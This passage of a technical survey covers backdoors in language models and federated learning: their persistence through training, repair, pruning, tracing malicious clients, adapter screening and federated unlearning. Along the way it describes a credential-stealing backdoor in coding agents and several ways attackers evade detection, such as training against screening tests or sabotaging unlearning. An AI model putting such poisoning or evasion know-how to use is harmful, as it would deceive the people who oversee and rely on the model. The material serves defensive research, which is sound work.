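A free-text behaviour gives a cleaner measurement, because an unpoisoned model would almost never produce it by accident. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen models for software engineering, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a model read a particular comment in a code file, it issued a command that would send the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions to programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

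Supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test prompts per model, a one-point change is indistinguishable from chance. So is the largest increase for these backdoors, from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task. The evidence therefore shows that reinforcement learning generally preserved the remaining backdoor, but not that it strengthened it.

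A success rate of 7% may sound low, but an attacker who can plant the comment repeatedly doesn't need a high one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.07, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%.$$

At 20% it is 89%.

Zhan and colleagues have not established why the two stages differ. Supervised fine-tuning may change more of the model's weights because it makes the model imitate text it might not have written, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens some of the model's own attempts over others. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never attempts the theft, so no reward discourages it. The stages also differed in length (3,000 updates against 150 steps), so the experiment doesn't compare equal amounts of training. But in the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents*, reinforcement learning also failed to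 remove the insecure-code backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues found that more fine-tuning could lower the backdoor's success rate further, but continuing on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor. The success rate also rose and fell instead of declining steadily. If it had kept falling at a constant rate in the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,000 updates would have reduced it from 20% to 4%.

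The result for the largest model needs some caution, because the backdoored model worked poorly and the backdoor might fade differently in one that still worked well. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software problems, before the backdoor was planted, 6.7% afterwards, and 4.7% at the end of training. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed something wrong.

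In terms of the toy model, these experiments show that honest training can shrink $x$ substantially even without the trigger. But the baseline measurements in both papers used ordinary backdoors, and both papers show that backdoors last much longer when the attacker prepares them for later training.

### Repair without knowing the trigger

Ordinary training affects a backdoor only incidentally. Several methods try to weaken the backdoor deliberately without knowing its trigger, by creating a substitute trigger and training the model to ignore it.

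An early example is BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024. It relies on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a roughly uniform way. Instead of searching for words, the defender searches for a shift $\delta$ that has the same effect. As Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BackFlush*, the method looks for a single shift that causes harmful behaviour across many prompts and then trains the model to answer safely despite it. In simplified form, the two steps are

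$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(M_\theta(x;\delta),\, y_{\text{harmful}}\big), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \ell\big(M_\theta(x;\delta^{*}),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

where $M_\theta(x;\delta)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$ with the shift added. The defender has to specify $y_{\text{harmful}}$, so the method depends on guessing what the backdoor does. A server worried about lost refusals could do that easily. It would be much harder for a model that recommends one company's drug whenever a prompt mentions a particular hospital.

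BackFlush is meant to work without such a guess. The defender teaches the model some new auxiliary associations and then makes it forget them, expecting the unknown backdoor to disappear along with them. If $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss on ordinary data and $L_{\text{aux}}$ the loss on the auxiliary data, the simplest version first minimises

$$L_{\text{keep}} + L_{\text{aux}}$$

and then

$$L_{\text{keep}} - L_{\text{aux}}.$$

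Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for wrong answers on the auxiliary data. Rachapudi and colleagues found that this removed backdoors but destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it. Their final version makes the model forget less aggressively, by rotating its embeddings (its internal representations of words). They report an attack success rate of about 1% and accuracy of about 99% on clean inputs.

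A watermark works in the same way as a backdoor, with a secret trigger that produces a fixed response. A repair that removes the backdoor but preserves the watermark must therefore exploit some difference between them, and a backdoor that resembled the watermark closely enough might also survive the repair.

BackFlush also includes a detection step. It compares the suspect model with a clean one on examples of a new, artificial backdoor, and flags the suspect if its initial loss is lower by more than a set threshold. The idea is that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. A federated server could use the base model for comparison, but the global model has also learned from the clients' data, which might lower its loss even if it has no backdoor.

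*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar strategy much more thoroughly. Its models were versions of Qwen3-8B that use tools on a person's behalf and respond to a trigger by doing something harmful, such as deleting files or transferring money. The triggers included locations, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger or the harmful action. It installs a backdoor of its own, then trains the model to behave normally when its own trigger appears.

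Across 115 experiments, installing the defender's backdoor alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action instead. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived. When the model learned to continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the model learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

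Backdoors were harder to remove when one model contained several. When two to four were planted together, the defender's installation step erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning still removed 19 of 21 in one set of tests. If the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning it directly also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models.

These are the strongest results here for repair without the trigger, but the experimental design may explain part of the success. Every backdoor, including the defender's, made the model write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, which Huang and colleagues used to measure whether the model had recognised a trigger. Because the original and defensive backdoors shared this structure, unlearning one may have affected the other more than it would affect an attacker's backdoor without such a phrase. All the experiments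 also used the same base model.

Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired model's activations by translating them into words. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but some of its middle layers still contained traces of words related to the backdoor. Tests of superficial repair are needed to determine whether those traces would let the behaviour return.

### Pruning

If a backdoor occupies a small part of the network, a defender might be able to remove that part. Pruning removes components from a model or sets some of its weights to zero, usually to make it smaller. Hughes and colleagues tested five ways of pruning the backdoored models in ToxScreen, removing 10%, 50% or 90% of the targeted components or weights. They expected pruning to damage backdoors more than general ability, because a model learns a backdoor from a narrow set of examples and its general ability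 from enormous amounts of varied text.

The results below are for removing half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusals | 21% | 7% to 10% | about 58% | 43% to 45% |
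| Negative tone | 46% | about 26% | 58% | about 44% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that pruning preferentially weakened the refusal backdoors but not the negative-tone ones. The negative-tone backdoors weakened by about 43%, but the models' knowledge, measured as the score above random guessing, fell by about as much (42%, from 33 points to 19). Pruning was a poor trade-off even for the refusal backdoors, which weakened by 52% to 67% while knowledge, by the same measure, fell by 39% to 45%.

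Setting individual weights to zero throughout the model reduced the refusal backdoors further, to about 2%, but also lowered MMLU to 30%, close to chance. A model this damaged may fail to help with a harmful request because it can no longer write a useful answer. At 90% pruning, the negative-tone backdoors appeared to get stronger, rising to between 61% and 81%. MMLU was at chance level by then, and the language model that judged the tone may have classified garbled text as negative.

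Pruning might work better when followed by fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which this combination weakened or removed some backdoors that had resisted either method alone. A federated server would have to do the fine-tuning without the clients' data, and the more it pruned, the more it would have to restore of what the model had learned from the clients.

### Repair with a known trigger

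Repair becomes much easier for a defender who has the trigger, who can then train the model on prompts that activate the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example using models that generate text by filling in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. After locating the trigger, the researchers used it to retrain the model on 512 ordinary prompts, with the model itself as the teacher. This required neither correct answers nor a clean reference model. Over 600 steps that changed only a LoRA adapter, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average usefulness score went from 3.57 to 3.56.

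The trigger might come from an audit or from a user who notices a strange answer. *Patcher* (2026) describes a repair that starts from one such report. It measures how strongly each token in the reported prompt influenced the model's answer and keeps the most influential ones as the probable trigger. It then inserts these tokens, in their original order, at random positions in other harmful prompts and trains the model on the results. Varying the position helps prevent the model from learning to behave well only on the reported prompt.

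In a federation, a client could send the server that one prompt, or remove any private details and send only the suspicious words. The approach is less suited to semantic triggers, because the repair might cover only the wording in the reported prompt.

With the trigger, a defender can also edit the weights without any training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents evidence that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction $d$ in a model's internal activations. The simplest edit would prevent a weight matrix $W$ from writing anything along that direction:

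$$W' = (I - dd^{\top})\,W.$$

The researchers found, however, that the backdoor direction $d$ overlaps with the directions that control refusals, so removing it makes the model less safe. For example, if $d$ and a refusal direction $r$ are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing $d$ reduces $r$ to $r - 0.6d$, which has length 0.8. The paper's method, NEEDLE, edits the layers one after another while preserving the refusal part. Across two model families and six attacks, it left a lower attack success rate than the comparison methods, and it completely removed a backdoor that inserted code.

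Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, first identify the modules that transmit the backdoor. They use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones carry a behaviour, and they estimate how sensitive the model is to changes in each module's weights. They then apply a small, low-rank correction to only the most influential modules. On poisoned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, this substantially suppressed the backdoor and preserved normal behaviour, whether the trigger came at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. The method probably needs prompts that contain the trigger, since it traces behaviour that the trigger causes. The test is also modest because the model has only 1 billion parameters.

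### When the poison is in the adapter

Luong and Chen report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that clean fine-tuning with LoRA is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from poisoned pre-trained models. They attribute this partly to the weakness of LoRA updates, whose singular values are far smaller than those of the original weights. For example, if the poisoned matrix amplifies a trigger's direction by a factor of 10 and the largest singular value of the repair is 0.5, the repair can reduce that factor to 9.5 at best. The updates also align only weakly with the clean task and still overlap with directions that respond to the trigger.

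A federated server is better placed to repair a backdoor that a client planted. The poison is in the adapter, whose singular values should be similar in size to those of a repair, and the server can retrain the matrices that contain it. Luong and Chen's first obstacle should therefore be smaller, but their second could remain, since nothing in clean data pushes the weights in the right direction. The masked diffusion experiment suggests that direction matters more than size, because an adapter suppressed a backdoor almost completely once the defender could train on the trigger.

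There is little direct evidence on adapter-only poisoning. Ye and colleagues repaired a poisoned adapter by training it further, but the damage did not depend on a trigger. The researchers who replicated *Sleeper Agents* also tested a sleeper agent that someone else had made with LoRA, and ordinary fine-tuning removed its backdoor with little loss of ability. The same was true of two other teams' models, so the adapter may not have been the reason. Isolating the adapter's effect would require planting the same backdoor to the same strength in an adapter and in the full weights, then applying the same repair to both. None of the experiments described here did that, so they don't show that adapter-only backdoors are easier to remove.

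If the base model is clean, discarding the adapter and returning to $W_0$ is certain to remove everything the attacker contributed, but it also removes everything the model learned from honest clients. Scaling the adapter down weakens both, and the backdoor may not fade before the useful skills do. Reverting to a checkpoint from before the attack loses less, but this is possible only if the server saved one and knows when the attack began.

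If the trigger is unknown, the server operator could first try supervised fine-tuning on varied, trusted data, or the install-and-unlearn procedure, since both have removed most of the backdoor behaviour in some models. However, the operator would have no triggered prompts to confirm the result. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, discarding the adapter is safer, unless the operator can identify the responsible client and remove only that client's contribution.

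## Tracing malicious clients and removing their contributions

A server that saved each client's updates can use them after an attack is discovered to calculate which clients pushed the model towards the bad behaviour. It can then try to remove those clients' contributions while keeping what the model learned from the others. But the server has to start saving updates before anyone suspects an attack, and it can't save individual updates if secure aggregation hides them.

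### From one bad answer to the responsible clients

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced the tracing method FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. It starts from a single input that the deployed model got wrong because of the attack, such as a tweet labelled negative because it contained the trigger. A user or an automatic detector must first notice the error.

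During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates at regular intervals. Let $z$ be the misclassified input, $y$ the attacker's label, $w_t$ the global model in round $t$ and $g_t^{(i)}$ the update from client $i$. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently answers $y$. The influence score of client $i$ is

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t \,\nabla \ell(z, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)},$$

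where the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. Each term estimates how much the loss would have fallen if the server had applied that client's update alone.

In the ten-client example, the attacker moves its copy along $x$ by 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in the first three rounds, and the honest clients don't move theirs. If $\alpha_t = 1$ and the loss falls by 2 for each unit of $x$, the attacker's score is $2 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 5.42$ and each honest client's score is zero.

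Real scores are harder to separate because an honest client with many negative tweets also gets a high score. Its updates make the model more likely to label anything negative. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, for an unrelated input with the same label, such as a string of random words. The honest client scores highly on both inputs, while the attacker scores highly only on the one with the trigger.

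The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores $(s, s')$ and keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive. It flags a group if its ratio $s'/s$ is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. For example, if two attackers each have $s = 5$ and $s' = 1$, and two honest clients each have $s = 5$ and $s' = 6$, the combined ratio is $14/20 = 0.7$. The server flags the attackers, whose ratio is 0.2, but not the honest clients, whose ratio is 1.2.

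Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with three attacks on each. It correctly classified 95% to 100% of the clients. A fifth of the clients were malicious, so a method that flagged nobody would have scored 80%. On the tweets, where the model was a small LSTM, FLForensics found all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged zero to three of the 80 honest clients. When it used only the first score, it wrongly flagged eight to ten.

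### When tracing accuses the wrong client

The result depends heavily on the first incident. The lowest ratio among the groups can't be higher than the combined ratio, so if any group has a positive average score, the server always flags at least one. If the reported error was an ordinary mistake, the server will flag honest clients.

Jia and colleagues added a preliminary check to distinguish errors caused by an attack from ordinary ones. In a test with 50 examples of each, it correctly classified 96% of the attack errors and 98% of the ordinary ones. Ordinary errors are usually far more common, however. If one reported error in a hundred came from an attack, about two thirds of the errors the check attributed to an attack would be ordinary mistakes. A person should therefore confirm the trigger before the federation accuses anyone, for instance by removing the suspicious words and seeing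 whether the answer changes.

Weak attacks are also harder to trace. When each attacker poisoned its update in a random fifth of the rounds, the attack success rate fell to 20%, and FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers. Jia and colleagues argue that attackers can avoid detection only by making the attack less effective. That is less reassuring for a language model, because an attacker can try the attack repeatedly.

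FLForensics would also need changes for a small federation. The experiments had 40 or 100 clients, and a group had to contain at least seven clients. One malicious hospital among ten can't form a group, so the server would have to treat it as an outlier. The rule for outliers takes its threshold from the groups with positive scores, and there may not be any. With ten clients, it might be simpler for a person to inspect the scores.

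FLForensics doesn't work on attacks that damage the model's answers in general, such as a broad loss of refusals, because the misclassified input is then no different from the comparison input. For that kind of damage, the server of a language-model federation could load each saved adapter onto the base model and send it harmful requests. Adapters from the early rounds would be the most informative. In later rounds, every client starts from a contaminated global adapter, so the honest clients' adapters would comply too.

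### What it costs to keep the updates

An adapter with 20 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 40 MB. For 100 clients over 200 rounds, the server would need

$$100 \times 200 \times 40\text{ MB} = 800\text{ GB},$$

which fits on one ordinary disk. If the clients trained all the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, each update would be 14 GB and the total would be 280 TB.

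Some adapters are larger, such as those of Biswas and colleagues at 77 and 82 MB, which would double the 800 GB. But the server doesn't have to save every round. With one of their image datasets, Jia and colleagues classified all the clients correctly using 50 saved rounds out of 1,500, and 97% of them using 10. Ten rounds of 40 MB adapters from 100 clients would take only 40 GB, though nobody has shown that ten are enough for a language model. The server should choose the rounds at random and keep the choice secret, because an attacker who knew the schedule could behave honestly whenever the server was saving.

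Privacy is a more serious obstacle to storing updates than disk space. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) warn in *FedUP* that someone who broke into the server could use stored updates to reconstruct the clients' private data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk for break-ins after training. An intruder who was there from the start could have copied the updates as they arrived, whether or not the server kept them.

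### Screening adapters before averaging

If a client's poison never enters the global model, nobody has to trace or remove it. Biswas and colleagues designed a screening method, CHORUS, for their decentralized federation, in which each party exchanges adapters with three neighbours. Each party tests the adapters it receives before averaging them with its own, and it can do this without knowing the attacker's trigger.

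The first test relies on a backdoored adapter's tendency to readily imitate a refusal. The receiver picks an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and writes a prompt with a few example questions and answers. In one example, the model refuses a request that contains the word. The prompt ends with a new request containing the same word, and the receiver counts how often the adapter refuses it. All the receivers share their counts and reject the adapter if most of them saw refusals more than 25% of the time.

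The second test checks whether the adapter has memorised a particular refusal. The receiver collects phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measures how much more likely each phrase becomes after it appears in an example. Call this increase $\Delta$. A model that already knows the phrase by heart has little to gain from the example, so the receiver compares the sender's adapter with its own:

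$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sender}}}{\Delta_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

In one case, the example raised the log-probability per token by 1.07 in the receiver's adapter and lowered it by 0.08 in the attacker's, so the ratio of the attacker's change to the receiver's was about $-0.07$. CHORUS rejects an adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase.

Without screening, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours averaged 48% to 63%, depending on the model and dataset. CHORUS lowered it to at most 2.2%, about the same as when the neighbours knew which party was malicious. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. In the setting where Biswas and colleagues ran the two tests separately, each test missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. An attacker who trained specifically against the first test eventually got past it, but the second test still rejected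 its adapter.

These results are much better than those of most audits of finished models, and they come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But all the backdoors caused refusals, and both tests check for refusals. Detecting planted code vulnerabilities or slanted advice would require other tests. CHORUS also requires a majority of each party's neighbours to be honest, and it made training take three to four times as long.

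### What averaging and secure aggregation hide

CHORUS depends on catching a backdoored adapter before an honest party averages it into its own. After that, the honest party passes the backdoor on to its neighbours, so finding the backdoor in a party's adapter doesn't prove that the party planted it. The second test can also fail, because the receiver ignores any phrase that its own adapter has already learned well, to avoid rejecting adapters over stock phrases. If its own adapter has absorbed the backdoor, the receiver may ignore the attacker's refusal too.

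Biswas and colleagues found that other kinds of evidence can also be misleading. They tried a classifier that looks for backdoors in an adapter's weights, and it identified an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters. When the attacker averaged them in as the others did, the classifier detected none of its 22 adapters, although the backdoor worked every time. The classifier had been detecting the lack of averaging rather than the backdoor. They also trained an adapter with a long trigger in 30% of its examples, then searched 586,120 characters of its output for leaked training data and never found the trigger.

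Secure aggregation creates the same difficulty for a central server from the first round. The influence score depends linearly on the update, so a server that sees only the sum of the updates can calculate only the sum of the scores:

$$\sum_i s_{i,t} = -\alpha_t \,\nabla \ell(z,y;w_t)^{\top} \sum_i g_t^{(i)}.$$

This shows in which rounds the model moved towards the attacker's answer, but not which client moved it. If different clients take part in each round, the server could check whether the total tends to be higher when a particular client takes part. That would take many rounds and would recover some of the information that secure aggregation is supposed to protect. If all ten clients take part in every round, the server can't make this comparison.

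*IndexGuard* offers a compromise for federated adapters in which each client reports only which parts of its adapter changed the most. The server compares these lists and filters out suspicious groups before averaging. The paper reports that this detects backdoored clients across several attacks, tasks and models and preserves normal accuracy. The lists should be small enough to keep for later tracing, but a malicious client could report a false one, so the server would need some assurance that each list matches the hidden update.

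### A record that an auditor can recompute

Saved updates show what each client sent but not how it produced them. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose a more complete record called proof-of-training-steps. For each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the batch of data, the settings, and the weights before and after. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting point and accepts it if

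$$\| W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}} \| < \epsilon.$$

Hardware and randomness cause small differences even between honest runs, so the auditor repeats the training several times to find a suitable $\epsilon$. It recomputes only the last layers, which makes checking a step three times as fast as training it. A trainer that declared one batch but used another would normally end up with different weights from the auditor's. Seddik and colleagues want auditors to check each step as it happens, to catch attacks immediately, but an auditor could also check the steps later if someone stored the records.

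The check verifies only that the trainer used the data it declared, so a client that declares a poisoned batch will pass. The batch then remains on record, which could help if an honest client unknowingly picked up poisoned text, because an investigator could trace the behaviour to particular examples.

This method would compromise privacy more than saving updates does, because the auditor has to see the training data. The auditor might have to work inside each client's organisation and send the server only a verdict. The experiments used one trainer and one auditor rather than a federation. Their models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the trainer could change all the weights. Seddik and colleagues focus on the final layer, which turns activations into words. Adapters such as those of Biswas and colleagues don't change that layer, so the auditor would have to recompute adapter weights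 instead.

### Retraining and replay

The surest way to remove an identified client's contributions is to retrain from the base model with the remaining clients. This works only as well as the tracing, because any attackers that were missed stay in the training. In one image experiment, FLForensics found 18 of 20 attackers. Jia and colleagues retrained without those 18, and the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%.

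Federated unlearning tries to get a result similar to full retraining with less work. A server that has saved every update could replay the training run without the attackers' updates. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor disappeared, but only because the model no longer worked. It misread 85% to 89% of ordinary digits, close to the 90% expected from random guessing, compared with 5% to 6% after full retraining.

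Simple replay fails because each honest client calculated its update for a particular version of the global model. Removing the attackers changes later versions of the model, so the old updates no longer fit. FedEraser, one of two earlier methods that correct for this, has the remaining clients do a little new training, then combines the direction of each new update with the length of the old one. If the old update had length 5 and the new one points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the server uses $(3, 4)$.

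FedRecover instead estimates what each client would have sent. If the client sent $\tilde g$ when the model was at $\tilde w$, the estimate for the new model $w$ is

$$\bar g = \tilde g + H\,(w - \tilde w),$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. In one dimension, suppose the client sent a gradient of 4 at $\tilde w = 2$, and the gradient changes by 2 per unit of weight. At $w = 1.5$ the estimate is $4 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 3$. The server can't calculate $H$ exactly for a large model, so it approximates it from recent rounds and occasionally asks the clients for real updates to correct the errors.

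### Removal with a short history

Newer methods start from the poisoned model and need only recent updates. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, FAUN. The server averages the last ten updates from each identified attacker to estimate which way that attacker was pushing the model. It then adjusts that direction to harm the model as much as possible on a small set of clean data, and subtracts the result from the model. The server repeats this for about ten rounds while the honest clients keep training, after which they continue alone.

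The table gives the results for a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, with 6 malicious clients out of 20. Crab is a version of FedEraser that replays only selected rounds and clients.

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
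| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

FedEraser and FedRecover took longer than full retraining and produced less accurate models. FedRecover is meant to save the clients work as well as time, by having the server estimate their updates. But the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method when the clients are willing to train again.

FAUN also reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, from 88.2% to 1.3%. The only text experiment used AG News, a dataset of news articles that the model sorts into four categories. The rate fell from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% after retraining. Accuracy on ordinary articles was 90.2%, almost the same as after retraining. The model was FastText, a simple classifier that is far smaller than a language model and doesn't generate text.

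Anyone who implements FAUN should check the signs in its equations. As printed, both ordinary training and removal subtract the clients' gradients, so the removal step would push the model further in the attackers' direction instead of back.

FedUP, a method by Romandini and colleagues, needs only the weights that clients sent in the last round. The server compares the malicious clients' weights with the honest clients', finds large weights that differ most between the two groups, and sets those weights to zero in certain layers of the global model. A few rounds of training with honest clients then repair the side effects. Romandini and colleagues tested three models on two datasets, with backdoors and with deliberately mislabelled data. They report that accuracy on the malicious data fell to the level of a retrained model, while performance on honest data held up.

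Any client could turn out to be malicious, so the server has to save every client's recent updates. With 100 clients and 40 MB adapters, that means 40 GB for FAUN's ten rounds or 4 GB for FedUP's one. Both methods also need the attack to be visible in the saved rounds. If the attacker left fifty rounds before anyone noticed the backdoor, its last updates may no longer be on the server. Even if the attacker stayed, its recent updates may show only faint signs of the attack.

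A server can also try to remove poison without identifying an attacker. In one design, clients search their own data for suspicious examples during training, fit small generative models to them and send the server only those generators. After training, the server uses the generators to make inputs that resemble those containing the trigger, and trains the model not to favour any answer to them. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers. It seems best suited to poison that honest clients picked up by accident, since a malicious client has no reason to report its own examples. For a language model, the generators would have to produce text that contains the trigger or something close to it, which may be much harder than imitating a coloured patch on an image.

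### Attackers who take part in the unlearning

Most unlearning methods need the remaining clients to send new updates, so an attacker the server failed to identify can interfere with unlearning. Wang and colleagues tested this with 80 remaining clients, a fifth of them malicious. These attackers had behaved honestly during the original training, so their saved updates didn't reveal them. During unlearning they sent updates designed to keep the new model close to the poisoned one, an attack that Wang and colleagues call BadUnlearn.

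When the server combined updates by simple averaging, the backdoor's success rate was 99% before unlearning and 98% after FedRecover. The model misread only 4% of ordinary digits, so its accuracy on them would not have revealed that the unlearning had failed. The success rate was much lower with more robust ways of combining updates, but these had already kept it to 1% during the original training, leaving almost nothing to remove.

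The proposed defence, UnlearnGuard, relies more on saved updates and less on what clients send during unlearning. Like FedRecover, it estimates each client's update. In one version, the server accepts the estimate if it is no further from the client's recent saved updates than those updates are from one another. For example, if a client's recent saved updates differ by at most 3, the server rejects an estimate at a distance of 4 and asks the client for a real update. With UnlearnGuard, the backdoor's success rate after the same attack was 1% or less.

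A second version compares directions instead of distances. Its printed condition sets an upper limit on the similarity between the estimate and the saved updates, where one would expect a lower limit, so it would accept almost any estimate. If the experiments used the condition as printed, this version may have worked mainly because the server rarely requested anything from the clients.

UnlearnGuard works well against attackers who were honest until the unlearning began, but less well against those who poisoned the original training and escaped detection, because the server would base its estimates on their poisoned updates. Wang and colleagues prove that the unlearned model's weights stay within a certain distance of a retrained model's, but the proof assumes that the server found every attacker from the original training. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function with a single minimum,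 which neural networks don't have. Even when the weights are close, the two models can respond differently to a trigger.

An attacker can also abuse unlearning without sending poisoned updates. Romandini and colleagues describe attackers who trigger unlearning repeatedly so that training never converges, and FedUP limits how often unlearning can run.

### Whether this carries over to language models

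Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that machine unlearning failed to remove the effects of data poisoning. This concern applies most directly to methods that modify the poisoned model, such as FAUN and FedUP, because any poisoning they miss stays in the model. The low attack success rates measured after applying these two methods are some evidence that they work, but the tests used small classifiers and correctly identified every attacker. Full retraining avoids the problem because the new model never receives the removed clients' updates.

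None of the unlearning experiments described here used a federated language model that generates text. Some parts of these methods should transfer easily. For instance, the server could trace a backdoor by calculating influence scores from the loss on the attacker's whole answer instead of on a label. Pruning is less likely to transfer easily, because an adapter changes the model through the product $BA$. Setting one entry of $B$ to zero alters a whole row of that product, including what honest clients contributed to it.

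Adapters also weaken the case for avoiding retraining. The federation that Ye and colleagues repaired had needed only about 3,000 client training steps in total. If the remaining clients are available and the base model is trustworthy, repeating a run of that size may be easier than adapting an unlearning method that nobody has tested on a language model.

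## Evidence from federated systems in use

Operators have given the most detail about federated language models that suggest words on phone keyboards. Even the largest of these is about a thousand times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models in many of the experiments above. Groups of strangers have also trained much larger models over the internet, but those projects mostly pool computers rather than private data. Attackers face different obstacles in the two settings, and operators keep different evidence.

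### Keyboards, institutions and open training runs

The best-documented case is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models in use, each a small recurrent network for one language and region. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty. It also says that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, mainly because phones lack the memory and computing power for larger ones.

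Google has since moved training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, already in production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data and protected servers do the computing. Phones therefore no longer limit the size of the model.

Much less is publicly known about institutions that fine-tune a shared language model. The same paper mentions federated systems for hospitals' medical records and for fraud detection at banks, but doesn't say that either trains a language model. Most experiments use ten clients, which is similar to the size of these systems, so researchers have mostly studied the setting with the least public evidence of use.

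Open training runs have produced the largest models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model whose training was open to anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs. The paper compares it with INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, two earlier runs that admitted only approved participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained mostly on consumer hardware.

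| Model | Parameters | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard models, 2023 | 2.4 to 6.4 million | At least 6,500 phones per round, from populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million | Phones with the app |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes | Approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributor nodes over 40 days | Anyone whose software passed a check |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | On average, at most about 25 per round | Anyone with the hardware |

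The last figure is an estimate based on the amount of text each participant processed per step, the number of steps, and the total of about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The open runs are only loosely federated, because the participants train on public web text that the organisers supply. They still send updates for others to average, so a malicious participant can poison the model in much the same way. Because the official training data is public, an investigator can obtain it and, with enough computing power, train a clean model for comparison.

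### Realistic numbers of attackers

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that research on poisoning had assumed attackers control far too many clients. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's general accuracy had typically let the attacker control 20% to 50% of clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper proposed limits of 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data on phones and 0.01% for one who manipulates updates, which requires breaking into each device. An attacker who could break into devices on a large scale could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

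These limits are expert judgements rather than counts of compromised phones, and two of the four researchers worked at Google. The experiments tested only general loss of accuracy, on images and shopping records. With plain averaging, manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, while poisoned data from 0.1% of clients lowered it to 81.4%. Simple defences, such as limiting the length of each update, kept the loss below 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

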